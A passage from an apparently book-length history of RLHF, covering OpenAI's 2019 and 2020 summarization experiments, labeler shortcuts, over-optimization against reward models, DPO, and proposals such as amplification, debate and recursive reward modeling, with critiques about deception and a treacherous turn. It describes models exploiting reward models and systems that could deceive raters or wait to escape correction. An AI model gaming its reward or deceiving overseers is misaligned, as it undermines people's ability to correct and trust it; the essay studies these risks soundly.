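The model had learned to copy, although the researchers had not built in any mechanism for copying. In the TL;DR summaries, 71% of its sentences came straight from the post, and in the news summaries, 98% came straight from the article.

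The model was fairly selective about what it copied. Its summaries began with the first three words of the news article 78% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the article opened with an uninformative label such as "Winner:". On Reddit posts, it nearly always skipped openings such as "hi" and "okay". The authors called their models "smart copiers", but they did not credit the reward model with this selectivity, because GPT-2 also skipped such openings before fine-tuning.

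The one real advantage of copying was accuracy. For each model, the authors checked whether the source text supported every statement in 30 summaries of Reddit posts and 30 of news articles. The copying model's summaries were fully supported for 26 of the Reddit posts and 29 of the news articles, compared with only 6 of each for GPT-2 with no further training. The figures for the model trained by supervised fine-tuning were 8 and 19, and adding RLHF raised them only to 11 and 20. These models paraphrased more, but they often swapped people's names or combined separate sentences into a false statement.

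ROUGE is an automatic measure that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The copying model scored lower on ROUGE than the model trained by supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained both ways scored highest, but the labelers strongly preferred the copying model to both. ROUGE is crude, and the researchers wanted to train on human judgment partly to get away from measures like it, but here human judgment was not obviously the better guide.

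### What the labelers rewarded

The instructions given to labelers explain part of the copying. The researchers told them that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information that isn't in the text. The instructions did not mention copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied before it had any feedback, and those summaries were accurate. On this account, labelers followed the instructions by picking them, and training then made copying more common.

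Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human-written summary for 97% of the Reddit posts and 89% of the news articles. Accuracy can't fully explain this preference, because the human-written summaries were mostly accurate too. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post announcing the results, the OpenAI team disagreed with the labelers' choices and found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

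The team concluded that many labelers were taking a shortcut. Checking a paraphrase against an article takes time, but a copied sentence is easy to recognize and almost certain to be accurate. Labelers wanted to work quickly, and the rule "if the summary copies, then select it" let them do that.

This is a good inference, but no one seems to have asked the labelers. Poor human-written summaries may also have contributed. Reddit users wrote the summaries of the Reddit posts, and one summary of a long, heartfelt post about a musician reads in full "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeler could prefer three complete sentences to that without taking a shortcut. But this does not explain the results for news articles, which came with more careful summaries.

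The labelers did not agree with one another very often either. The researchers checked this on two tasks by having several people answer the same questions. Two people choosing at random among four texts would agree 25% of the time. Pairs of labelers agreed 38% of the time on happiness and 46% of the time on Reddit summaries. Pairs of authors agreed 62% and 61% of the time, so even people who knew exactly what they wanted often disagreed. An author and a labeler agreed 44% of the time on happiness and 38% of the time on summaries. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates for authors and labelers, but its appendix, which has the detailed results, gives them as the rates for pairs of labelers.)

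On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other somewhat more than they agreed with the authors. A shared shortcut would produce this difference, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be chance.

Scale AI tried to catch careless work. It mixed in test questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed, and it removed freelancers who did badly on them. But the test questions used text from the original GPT-2, so they looked less and less like the real questions as the policy changed. The researchers also needed answers within about 30 minutes to keep the training going, so the reward model might already have learned from a poor labeler's choices by the time Scale AI identified that person.

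This also limits what the 96% can show. The labelers who judged the finished model came from the same pool as those who had trained it, and Ziegler and colleagues called that kind of evaluation "perilous". The method worked very well at teaching the model what the labelers would choose, but the 96% does not show that the summaries were good.

A company that had paid for 60,000 labels would probably have seen this as a quality-control problem, which it was. For researchers who hoped to use human judgment to control much more capable systems, it also showed on a small scale how that could fail. In the 2017 experiments, people had wrongly believed that the robot hand was holding an object. Nobody was fooled by the copying model, since its summaries were accurate and the labelers could see what they were getting. But the labelers rewarded something different from what the researchers had in mind,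 and the model learned to produce what they rewarded. The researchers could tell because anyone can read a news article and judge a summary of it.

Ziegler and colleagues described their results as mixed and blamed the quality of the data more than the method. One of their ideas was to give labelers a clearer task, such as describing what is wrong with a summary or suggesting a correction, because two people who disagree about a summary's worst fault may still agree that both faults are real. They also planned to stop collecting labelers' choices during training. On Reddit posts, a model trained with choices collected during training had beaten one trained only on choices collected beforehand, by 64% to 36%, but results varied so much between runs that the researchers were unsure how much of the benefit was real. Instead, they would collect a large batch of choices, train the policy against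 a fixed reward model, and then collect another batch on the new policy's outputs, which would leave time between batches to check the labelers' work.

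## The 2020 summarization experiments

The GPT-2 team had blamed poor data more than the method for its summarizer's copying, so the next attempt began with the labelers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reported the results a year later. Six of its nine authors had also worked on the GPT-2 paper, and Christiano led the group, which OpenAI then called the Reflection team.

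The researchers trained only on Reddit posts this time and kept the news articles for testing, because a model can do well on news by copying an article's opening sentences, which already make a good summary. They started with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept about 123,000, each with a human-written summary of 24 to 48 tokens. Roughly two-thirds of the posts they kept were about relationships.

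### Closer work with labelers

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, so they had no financial reason to rush. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements and wrote instructions based on what they had learned. New contractors then took a paid training course, which sometimes showed them immediately which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the contractors who performed worst.

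Before reading a post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. The labeler then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how clearly.

The researchers collected the comparisons in large batches, as the GPT-2 team had planned. Later batches included some summaries from new policies, which gave some protection against the failure in Pong. By the paper's counts, a little under a quarter of the roughly 65,000 comparisons included a summary from a policy already trained with RL.

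On a sample of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The margins of error overlap, so labelers were probably no better than another researcher at predicting a researcher's choice. Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. These figures are hard to compare directly with those from 2019, when labelers chose among four texts, because guessing would give 50% agreement in 2020 but only 25% in 2019.

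The ratings of copied text show the change more clearly. In 2019, labelers had almost always preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary. The new labelers gave poor ratings to sentences copied from the posts. Some of the difference may come from the filtering, which removed many of the worst human-written summaries.

The reward model benefited more from additional labels than from cleaner ones. A majority vote of three labelers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler, but the researchers usually collected only one judgment per comparison so that they could label more comparisons. When they left out the less confident judgments, or those of the less reliable labelers, the reward model generally got worse.

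Agreement with researchers may be a less useful check on other tasks. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a 2022 project on AI assistants that found agreement between authors and raters did not reliably indicate how good a conversation was. A labeler can check a summary against the post, but often has nothing comparable to use when judging a conversation.

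### Training the models

The main models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, were both larger than the 2019 model. Each went through supervised fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries before any RL. The 2019 model that copied the most was trained without this step.

The reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned model and learned from pairs of summaries, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as in 2017.

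The researchers then trained the policy with PPO on a million summaries it generated. The KL penalty was the same as in 2019, except that it measured distance from the fine-tuned model, and β was 0.05. They also stopped sharing parameters between the policy and the value network, which predicts an unfinished summary's final score, because early updates to the value network had damaged the policy. RL for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

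### Results on Reddit posts

Labelers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only by supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, it was about 70%.

Some of that 70% came from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write close to the 48-token limit. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from the source of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate that the figure would be about 65% for summaries of equal length. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the feedback model and the supervised model of the same size.

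The policies also no longer relied on copying. In the larger feedback model's summaries, 46% of two-word sequences appeared in the post, compared with 49% for the supervised model of the same size and 61% for that model before fine-tuning.

In one post, a woman with two jobs had forgotten to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so she had no shifts that week. The larger supervised model wrote that she was scheduled for the wrong week. The model of the same size trained on human feedback got the facts right and added that she wanted to redeem herself. A labeler gave the first summary 3 out of 7 and the second 5. The woman's own summary got 6.

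The models beat the human-written summaries, but those were a weak benchmark. Labelers gave the top score to only 23% of them, compared with 45% of the larger feedback model's summaries. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had probably not reached human-level performance.

The judges also seem to have come from the same group of contractors who supplied the training comparisons, an arrangement the GPT-2 team had called perilous. It is less worrying here because labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time on these final evaluations, as often as they agreed with each other. There is therefore no sign that the labelers shared a habit the researchers would have rejected.

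### News articles

The researchers then gave the policies news articles, with no further training. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, a Google model fine-tuned on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human-written summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7B model fine-tuned on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
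| 6.7B model trained on feedback about Reddit posts | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |

The feedback model performed nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on news, with summaries a little over half as long, so it had evidently learned something about summarizing that was not specific to Reddit. OpenAI also said that, after controlling for length, its summaries were rated above the human-written ones. That claim needs some caution because it extrapolates from summaries of about 175 characters to summaries nearly twice as long.

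Labelers still preferred an article's first three sentences to every other summary. This time the researchers investigated why. They looked at 143 comparisons, found 20 in which a labeler had rated the copied sentences at least 3 points higher than the human-written summary, and read the labelers' explanations. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, often because its writer had assumed that readers would see the headline. In 10, it contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been reasonable. The 2019 labelers may therefore also have had better reasons for preferring copied sentences than the researchers thought at the time.

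### Training too hard against the reward model

The researchers also wanted to know how hard they could train a policy against a reward model before its scores stopped meaning anything.

The researchers trained a series of policies against a fixed, earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the strength of the KL penalty, β. The policies reached KL divergences from the starting model of 3.8 with β at 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07, and 19 at 0.05. The most extreme policy reached about 250. Over a 48-token summary, that makes each token on average about 180 times as likely as it was under the starting model.

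Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones, and the researchers compared the resulting win rates with those the reward model predicted. At first both rose, so moderate training improved the summaries. With further training, the predicted win rate kept rising while the real one fell. Eventually, higher reward model scores went with worse summaries. OpenAI noted that the best summaries scored about as high as the top 1% of human-written ones, which suggests that any policy scoring much higher is suspect.

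One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The most extreme policy's summary began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of other posts followed almost the same template. A landlord was stubbornly postponing a fridge repair, a roommate was stubbornly pocketing rent, and most ended with a crude demand for change and "pls" or "pls halp". You can still tell roughly what each post was about.

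The reward model's training examples included summaries from only one RL policy, which had a KL divergence of 1.8. The most heavily selected examples were the best of 63 attempts by a supervised model, which corresponds to a divergence of about 3.2. The reward model's scores at a divergence of 250 were therefore extrapolations to a kind of text that no labeler had seen.

The begging at the end may have a more specific cause. The researchers took human-written summaries of embarrassing stories, from a forum where people don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A later reward model of the same size scored the altered summary higher than the original about two-thirds of the time. Most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where people usually want advice, so the reward model had probably learned to treat a request for help as a sign of a good summary. RL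 then amplified this mild bias until the summaries regularly included such requests.

Any company using the method needs this result, because it shows that the KL penalty has to be strong enough and that someone has to keep reading the output, since people can't tell from the reward model's score when training has gone too far. The experiments also showed that a learned reward is a better target than ROUGE. When the researchers generated many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model to choose.

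The same experiment is a safety result because it measures a danger that *Concrete Problems* had mostly described through imaginary robots. The rallies in Pong and the faked grasp were single incidents, whereas Stiennon and colleagues varied the amount of optimization and plotted its effect on summary quality, which fell when they optimized too far. They could measure that decline only because labelers can judge a short summary. The bad summaries were also ridiculous, which made them easy to catch, but a more capable system's mistakes may not be.

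### The missing baseline

The models in the main comparison differed in their training data as well as their training method. The feedback models learned from thousands of hours of careful, paid work, while the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free. A model that imitated those summaries perfectly would win about half its comparisons with them, so imitation had little chance of reaching 61%. Perhaps paying the same contractors to write good summaries, and training a model to imitate those, would have worked as well. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged the problem and said that such a baseline would have been prohibitively expensive.

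Several of the same people ran the test a year later, as part of a project on summarizing novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had the same trained labelers both write summaries of short passages and compare summaries written by models. A model trained on 5,000 written summaries and then on 5,000 comparisons was about as good as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. A model trained on 10,000 of each beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries by a significant margin.

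Comparisons also took much less time. Labelers took about 6.5 minutes to read a passage and write a summary, but about 1.8 minutes per comparison, partly because they made three comparisons for each passage they read. The 20,000 written summaries therefore took about 2,170 hours, while the mixture that beat them took about 1,380.

This supports the 2020 claim, but comparisons did better only after the model had learned from many written examples. It is also a single experiment, on one kind of task with one round of RL, and the team that ran it had a stake in the result.

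Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, found a similar pattern across four tasks and more than 1,000 training runs. With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, it was usually best to spend most of the money on comparisons. In summarization, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations. But the demonstrations for that task were again Reddit users' own summaries, so this result has the same weakness as the 2020 comparison. The paper also found a fourfold reduction in examples on a test of general helpfulness, which is better evidence.

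### Was reinforcement learning necessary?

One early reader of the paper objected that it combined two nearly unrelated ideas. The first was to collect people's comparisons and train a model to predict them. The second was to use RL to make a language model score highly on any chosen measure of a whole text. The experiments showed that the combination worked but not how much each idea contributed. RL takes a lot of compute and is unreliable, and ordinary training on the next word had been good enough to produce GPT-3. If a summary gets one name wrong, a labeler could mark just the name instead of judging the whole summary.

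The strongest support for this objection came three years later from Stanford. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train a policy on comparisons with no RL and no separate reward model. They took the exact best solution for a reward with a KL penalty and turned it around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

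*Z*(*x*) is the factor that rescales the solution's probabilities. It is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the post, so it cancels when one summary's reward is subtracted from another's. If *y*<sub>w</sub> is the summary the labeler chose and *y*<sub>l</sub> is the one the labeler rejected, putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\rho(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\rho(y_l|x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

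If β is 0.1, and the policy has become 1,000 times as likely as the starting model to write the winning summary and one-tenth as likely to write the losing one, the natural logarithms of these ratios are 6.9 and −2.3. Their difference is 9.2, and multiplying it by β gives 0.92, which corresponds to a predicted 72% chance that the labeler prefers the winner. Training adjusts the policy directly until such predictions fit the labelers' choices.

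Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimization (DPO) on the comparisons that OpenAI had released in 2020. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO.

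So RL was not essential for getting good summaries out of those comparisons. But imitating only the preferred summaries barely improved on the supervised model, so the method still needed to learn from the rejected ones. The PPO models came from public software, not from OpenAI, so the test doesn't show that OpenAI's RL was worse.

Later evidence is more favorable to the original design. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) noted in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training a reward model and then using it to score new text usually works better than training directly on a fixed set of comparisons. This is odd, because a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. They proved that, under idealized assumptions, the two approaches should give equally good policies.

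Their preferred explanation is that judging is often easier than writing. A reward model can use the comparisons to learn a fairly simple rule for recognizing a good summary, and training on fresh text then only has to search among policies that do well by that rule. Learning to write good summaries directly from the same comparisons is harder. They tested this and other explanations on the same Reddit task, using the direct method's update rule throughout so that differences between it and PPO could not explain the results. This explanation had the most support, though they could not conclusively rule out the others.

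A reward model can also be learned without new human comparisons. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) describes a system that learned one from example summaries and used it to raise a small model's win rate from 24% to 33%. But the examples came from a larger model trained with RLHF, so people's comparisons had still shaped them.

The early objection was therefore right about PPO, which other methods can replace, but less right about the reward model. A reward model seems to help most when people, or models trained on their choices, can recognize good work more easily than a model can learn to produce it.

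## The authors' reason: a first step toward supervising AI that people cannot check

RLHF works only when people can tell good work from bad. Christiano expected AI systems to produce work that people could not judge, and he thought the most promising ways of helping people judge it would have to build on something like RLHF. So he wanted to get RLHF working first.

He gave his fullest account of this reasoning in early 2023, two years after he left OpenAI and soon after ChatGPT had made the method famous and, among safety researchers, controversial. Because he was defending the method by then, he may have made its history look tidier than it was. Readers can compare his account with work from 2015 to 2018, in which he and his co-authors had already published most of the argument.

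### The argument in steps

In 2023, Christiano said he had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and train it to take actions they would rate highly. Some other researchers hoped to write down human values formally, or to define a safer property such as having little impact on the world.

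He had written something similar on his blog in February 2017. He argued that training produces good behavior only if its objective is close enough to what people want, and that the most promising approach so far was to use extremely complex objectives, presumably learned ones. He added that he was working on a project in this area, probably the one that produced the Atari results four months later.

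The same post used city planning to show where the approach would fail. People could train a system to make plans that sounded good to them. But to train one that planned cities better than any person could, they would apparently have to spend billions of dollars trying out its ideas and telling it which ones worked.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei called such tasks "beyond human scale" in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Their examples included setting economic policy and keeping a large computer network secure. Nobody can take in enough information to judge an AI system that does these things. People can measure something simpler, such as how satisfied users say they are, but training a system hard to raise that measure might teach it to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an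 object was an earlier, small-scale example of a false appearance learned this way.

In a 2018 interview with Wiblin, Christiano said he expected competition to push people toward approving AI work they couldn't check. He imagined an AI that defended its design for a particle accelerator with physics nobody could follow. People could approve the design and see what happened, or reject it and permanently give up a large range of things AI could do for them. Because of this competition, he wanted alignment methods that reduced performance only a little. Anyone who used a method that reduced it a lot would fall behind those who didn't.

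In 2021, he told Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, what failure might look like. Once machines did nearly all the important thinking, he said, systems that weren't trying to do what people wanted would be like ten bad employees for every human being. By then, people might have no one else to delegate the work to, and no way to take it back.

His remedy was to give the human judges AI assistants. But people would still have to make the judgments, and AI would still have to learn from a number of judgments that was practical to collect. If RL could not learn Pong from a few thousand human judgments, there was little point in working out how to supervise an AI designing a city.

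Christiano's recollection that machine learning researchers dismissed the idea as impractical is the hardest part of the 2023 account to confirm. He wrote that many alignment researchers also dismissed it, and so weren't interested in what would go wrong if it worked. But in an early post preserved by Arbital, he had already written that the expense of human feedback seemed to be a serious obstacle to research on AI control, and that reducing it would let researchers start studying methods meant for more capable systems. He also thought that more human involvement in training was generally better for control, so making it cheaper would help the safer methods compete. In the abstract of their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote that they had reduced the cost of human oversight enough to use it with state-of-the-art RL systems.

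So he planned to build the simple version first, even though he expected it to run into trouble later. In 2023 he added that it is hard to interest people in a problem RLHF wouldn't fix if nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem. A working system would also show which of the predicted failures happened. He recalls intending to follow it with a first prototype of one of the remedies, using language models, around the end of 2018.

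### Three ways to help the judge

Researchers at the two laboratories published three such remedies in 2018. Five of the 2017 paper's six authors worked on at least one of them, so Christiano was evidently not the only one who planned to go beyond simple comparisons. He and Amodei helped write both of OpenAI's proposals, amplification and debate, while Leike, Martic and Legg helped write DeepMind's, recursive reward modeling.

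Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei illustrated amplification with a choice between two designs for a public transit system, and the example also applies to the other two proposals. Ordinary RLHF would train an AI to produce designs that people found impressive. People would find out whether those designs moved passengers well only after about ten years, too late to help train the AI.

**Amplification** lets the person split up the question. The person might ask the AI which design is more useful, which one costs less and what could go wrong with each. Separate copies of the AI answer these questions, and the person combines the answers into a verdict. The AI then learns to give that verdict without the intermediate questions. It also trains on the smaller questions, which the person splits up in the same way. For example, the question of which design is more useful can be split into how many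 people will ride and where the crowds will be.

At the start of training, the AI's answers are useless, so the person works alone and can answer only easy questions. The AI learns to copy those answers. The person can then use its help to answer slightly harder questions, which the AI learns next. For this to work, the person and several copies of the AI need to do only a little better together than one copy does alone. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it would be enough for ten copies working together to do 10% better than one. The AI is also supposed to learn the person's value judgments, such as how much risk a city should accept.

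They tested the idea on five puzzles. One used a fixed way of shuffling up to 64 items, and the question was where a particular item would end up after a given number of shuffles. The AI could look up the result of only one shuffle. To find an item's position after 40 shuffles, it could work out where the item would be after 20 and then ask the same question again from there:

$$\sigma^{40}(x) = \sigma^{20}(\sigma^{20}(x))$$

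Here σ stands for one shuffle and *x* for the item's starting position. With amplification, the AI learned the puzzles almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. Learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle.

A program supplied those demonstrations, though, and shuffles split very neatly into smaller steps. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up real tasks.

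These experiments had no reward model, because the AI learned by imitating the combined answers. But the researchers suspected that many important applications would need one. The reward model would learn from the judgments of a person working with copies of the AI, and RL would train the AI to score well on it. This is the same setup as in the Atari experiments, except that the person judging is better informed because the copies help.

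**Debate** gives the person two AI systems that check each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) arrives at this idea by considering harder and harder tasks. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can't demonstrate a robot's backflip, but they can recognize a good one. On harder tasks they may miss a subtle flaw, so a second system could point it out. The second system might also point out a flaw that isn't there, so the first system has to be able to answer it, and so on.

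In the transit example, one system recommends the first design and the other the second. The second system objects that the first design's central station will be dangerously crowded at rush hour. The first replies that the forecast behind this objection counts some passengers twice. They continue until they reach a point the person can settle, perhaps a single line in a table of passenger counts. The person then picks whichever system said the most useful true things, and RL trains both systems to win. The systems may recommend the same design, so neither has to defend a bad one.

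Here the reward model is trained to predict which side a person would pick, and it judges most of the debates because having people judge them all would be expensive. Irving and colleagues assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so they argued that the reward model would not have to be as capable as the debaters.

They supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Let *H* be a judge that can only do quick calculations, and let *q* be the question. The first debater can win if

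$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

In words, there is an opening statement *x*₀ such that, for every reply *x*₁, there is an answer *x*₂, and so on, until the judge is convinced. Alone, the judge can answer only questions in the class P, which computers can solve quickly. If a single system proposes answers for the judge to check, the judge can answer questions in NP, whose answers are quick to verify. A debate with enough rounds reaches PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

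One of their examples was counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge can only add and test whether one number is prime, and the question is how many primes there are below a million. The first debater gives a total and says how many of those primes are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, they are arguing about one number, and the judge can test it. If the total is correct (78,498), the opponent has no winning reply.

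This result assumes perfect debaters and a judge that never makes a mistake. With people and real AI systems, the proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their only formal experiment tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. A small neural network that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. They had two programs, one honest and one lying, take turns choosing pixels to reveal. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though it had to beat all nine possible lies.

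That is a large improvement, but neither program could misreport a pixel. Transit planners have no equally reliable evidence about how many people will ride a train in ten years. Irving and colleagues also worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and suggested using majority votes or training people to judge better. A later experiment found encouraging evidence that training models to win debates helps judges reach correct answers (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024).

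### DeepMind's version

**Recursive reward modeling** is the closest of the three to ordinary RLHF. Researchers first use RLHF to train assistants for narrow jobs that people can judge, such as estimating what a tunnel will cost. The assistants then help people compare designs for a whole transit system. Researchers train a new reward model on those comparisons and use it to train a more capable system with RL. That system can help people judge a harder task, and researchers repeat the process.

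In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) gave the example of an AI that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take people far too long, so assistants would summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. They considered their proposal a form of amplification, with the main difference that people split up the job of judging the result and don't have to explain how they would do the work themselves.

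"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" named the general problem "agent alignment" and defined it as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Its solution assumes that a model can learn those intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no question, because someone who can't work out the answer can't tell whether "yes" is right. According to the paper, asking for an explanation as well would usually solve this.

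Leike and colleagues wrote that success was not guaranteed, and they warned against reading their proposal as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. They did not know whether one assistant's small mistakes would become larger ones in the next system, and they left aside the question of whose intentions an AI should follow. They thought the approach's greatest weakness was possibly that systems could exploit errors in the reward model. In Atari experiments that some of them had helped run, a policy trained against a reward model that no longer received feedback got higher and higher scores from that model while its real game score collapsed.

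They pursued safety and usefulness together. They wanted aligned systems to cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned ones. In their introduction they anticipated AI that could order food, answer email or run a business, and they ended by suggesting that alignment research could get ahead of obstacles to deploying AI in the real world. Companies would want to use a method that met this standard. Its commercial value is therefore weak evidence against the authors' explanation, since they intended aligned systems to be commercially useful.

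### Why the plan needed language models

All three proposals depend on people and AI systems discussing the work, such as whether a bus route serves the people who need it. A simulated robot can't do that, and in 2018 AI wasn't good enough at language. The amplification experiments used strings of symbols, and the debate experiment used pixels. Irving and colleagues wrote that they eventually wanted debates in natural language, but that dialogue systems were still far from human performance. Christiano and colleagues noted that learning how a person splits up questions in realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model.

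Leike and colleagues at DeepMind expected language to make feedback more efficient, because people naturally use it to explain what they want. They also hoped that a reward model that worked through language would generalize in ways people could predict and be easier to interpret.

This helps explain the move from robots to GPT-2. In the authors' plan, text mattered mainly because people and their AI assistants would use it to examine the work of other systems. Writing happier stories and summarizing Reddit posts were reasonable tasks for learning how to train a language model on human judgments, even though they have little to do with danger.

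### Could it have worked?

A mistaken plan can still be the real reason for a piece of work. But if this plan had no chance of succeeding, calling RLHF a step toward alignment would have misled people, even if the authors were sincere. Critics within the safety community have argued something close to this.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that training powerful AI on human feedback alone would probably lead to an AI takeover. A system that understood its situation could earn high ratings by deceiving the people who rated it. It could also wait to misbehave until it was strong enough to stop them from correcting it, a change of behavior that safety researchers call a treacherous turn.

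Christiano largely agreed about RLHF on its own, as Cotra herself said, and his 2023 account lists the treacherous turn among the difficulties that could make the simple method unworkable. Cotra still thought researchers had good reasons to develop it. Human feedback was better than rewards that a computer could calculate automatically, researchers needed it before they could test debate or recursive reward modeling, and it gave them a realistic baseline to compare other methods against.

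It is harder to say whether better judges would solve the problem. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, counted amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling among the major contenders in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He assessed each proposal's outer alignment, which is whether training rewards the right thing, separately from its inner alignment, which is whether the resulting system actually pursues it.

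Assistants who spot a hidden flaw in a transit design improve outer alignment, but they may not help with a system that produces excellent designs during training because it is waiting for a chance to do something else. Hubinger therefore combined the proposals with other safeguards, such as tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. Christiano had also long been interested in adversarial training, which means searching for situations that make a system misbehave and training it on them. In 2023 he called it a completely open question whether such deception would appear despite simple precautions. He thought the existing arguments showed that it was plausible, but that they could not justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%.

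Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had made a more basic objection in 2018, when amplification was new. He thought Christiano tended to assume "We train for X and get X". Yudkowsky expected training to produce something that mostly resembled X but had strange distortions, and he doubted that anyone could safely build a much more capable system out of many such parts. He accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, but he didn't think this was true of a system trained with RL to win a person's approval.

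This objection gets some support from the 2020 summaries that contained pleas for help even though the researchers had trained the model to write good summaries. Leike and colleagues had already raised the same question, whether errors would accumulate from one stage to the next, and left it open. Christiano's reply in 2023 was mainly about timing. He wrote that almost all the arguments that the approach must fail apply to systems more capable than people, and that nobody knows how much more capable those systems would have to be. He thought debate and recursive reward modeling could plausibly align systems somewhat beyond human level, and that solving the problems within reach would also make the rest easier to work on.

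That reply is reasonable, but it limits the plan to supervising the first systems that exceed human ability. It leaves open what to do about later ones.

According to Christiano, some people in the safety community complained that RLHF covers up problems. They argued that training a model to stop doing things that look bad makes it harder to study the things that look fine but aren't, and makes developers feel safer than they should. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or deliberately use a weak judge and have a stronger one check the results. He thought RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of a system misleading its judges. He also doubted that developers without RLHF would look for deeper solutions, because they had plenty of other quick fixes to try first.

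He was right that the method produced useful failures, such as the faked grasp and the over-optimized summaries. But the complaint is about failures people can't see, and they could see what was wrong in both of these cases. He also suggested checking a weak judge against a stronger one, which helps only where a stronger one exists.

The last objection is that the approach is hopeless, and that working on RLHF hides this by making the field look as if it is advancing. Yudkowsky's view comes close to this, since by Christiano's account he often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work. In a discussion with Christiano in December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture raised the related worry that alignment researchers got too little feedback to know whether they were making progress, and that funders could not tell good work from bad.

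Christiano conceded that if the approach could not work, most of RLHF's benefits would not be real, which would be a powerful argument against it. But he disagreed about the feedback, telling Alfour that researchers could almost certainly produce reward hacking in the lab before it became dangerous and measure whether their fixes worked. He also thought people could build complicated systems in small steps, and that some of the ideas Yudkowsky rejected were not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters.

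### When work on RLHF counts as alignment research

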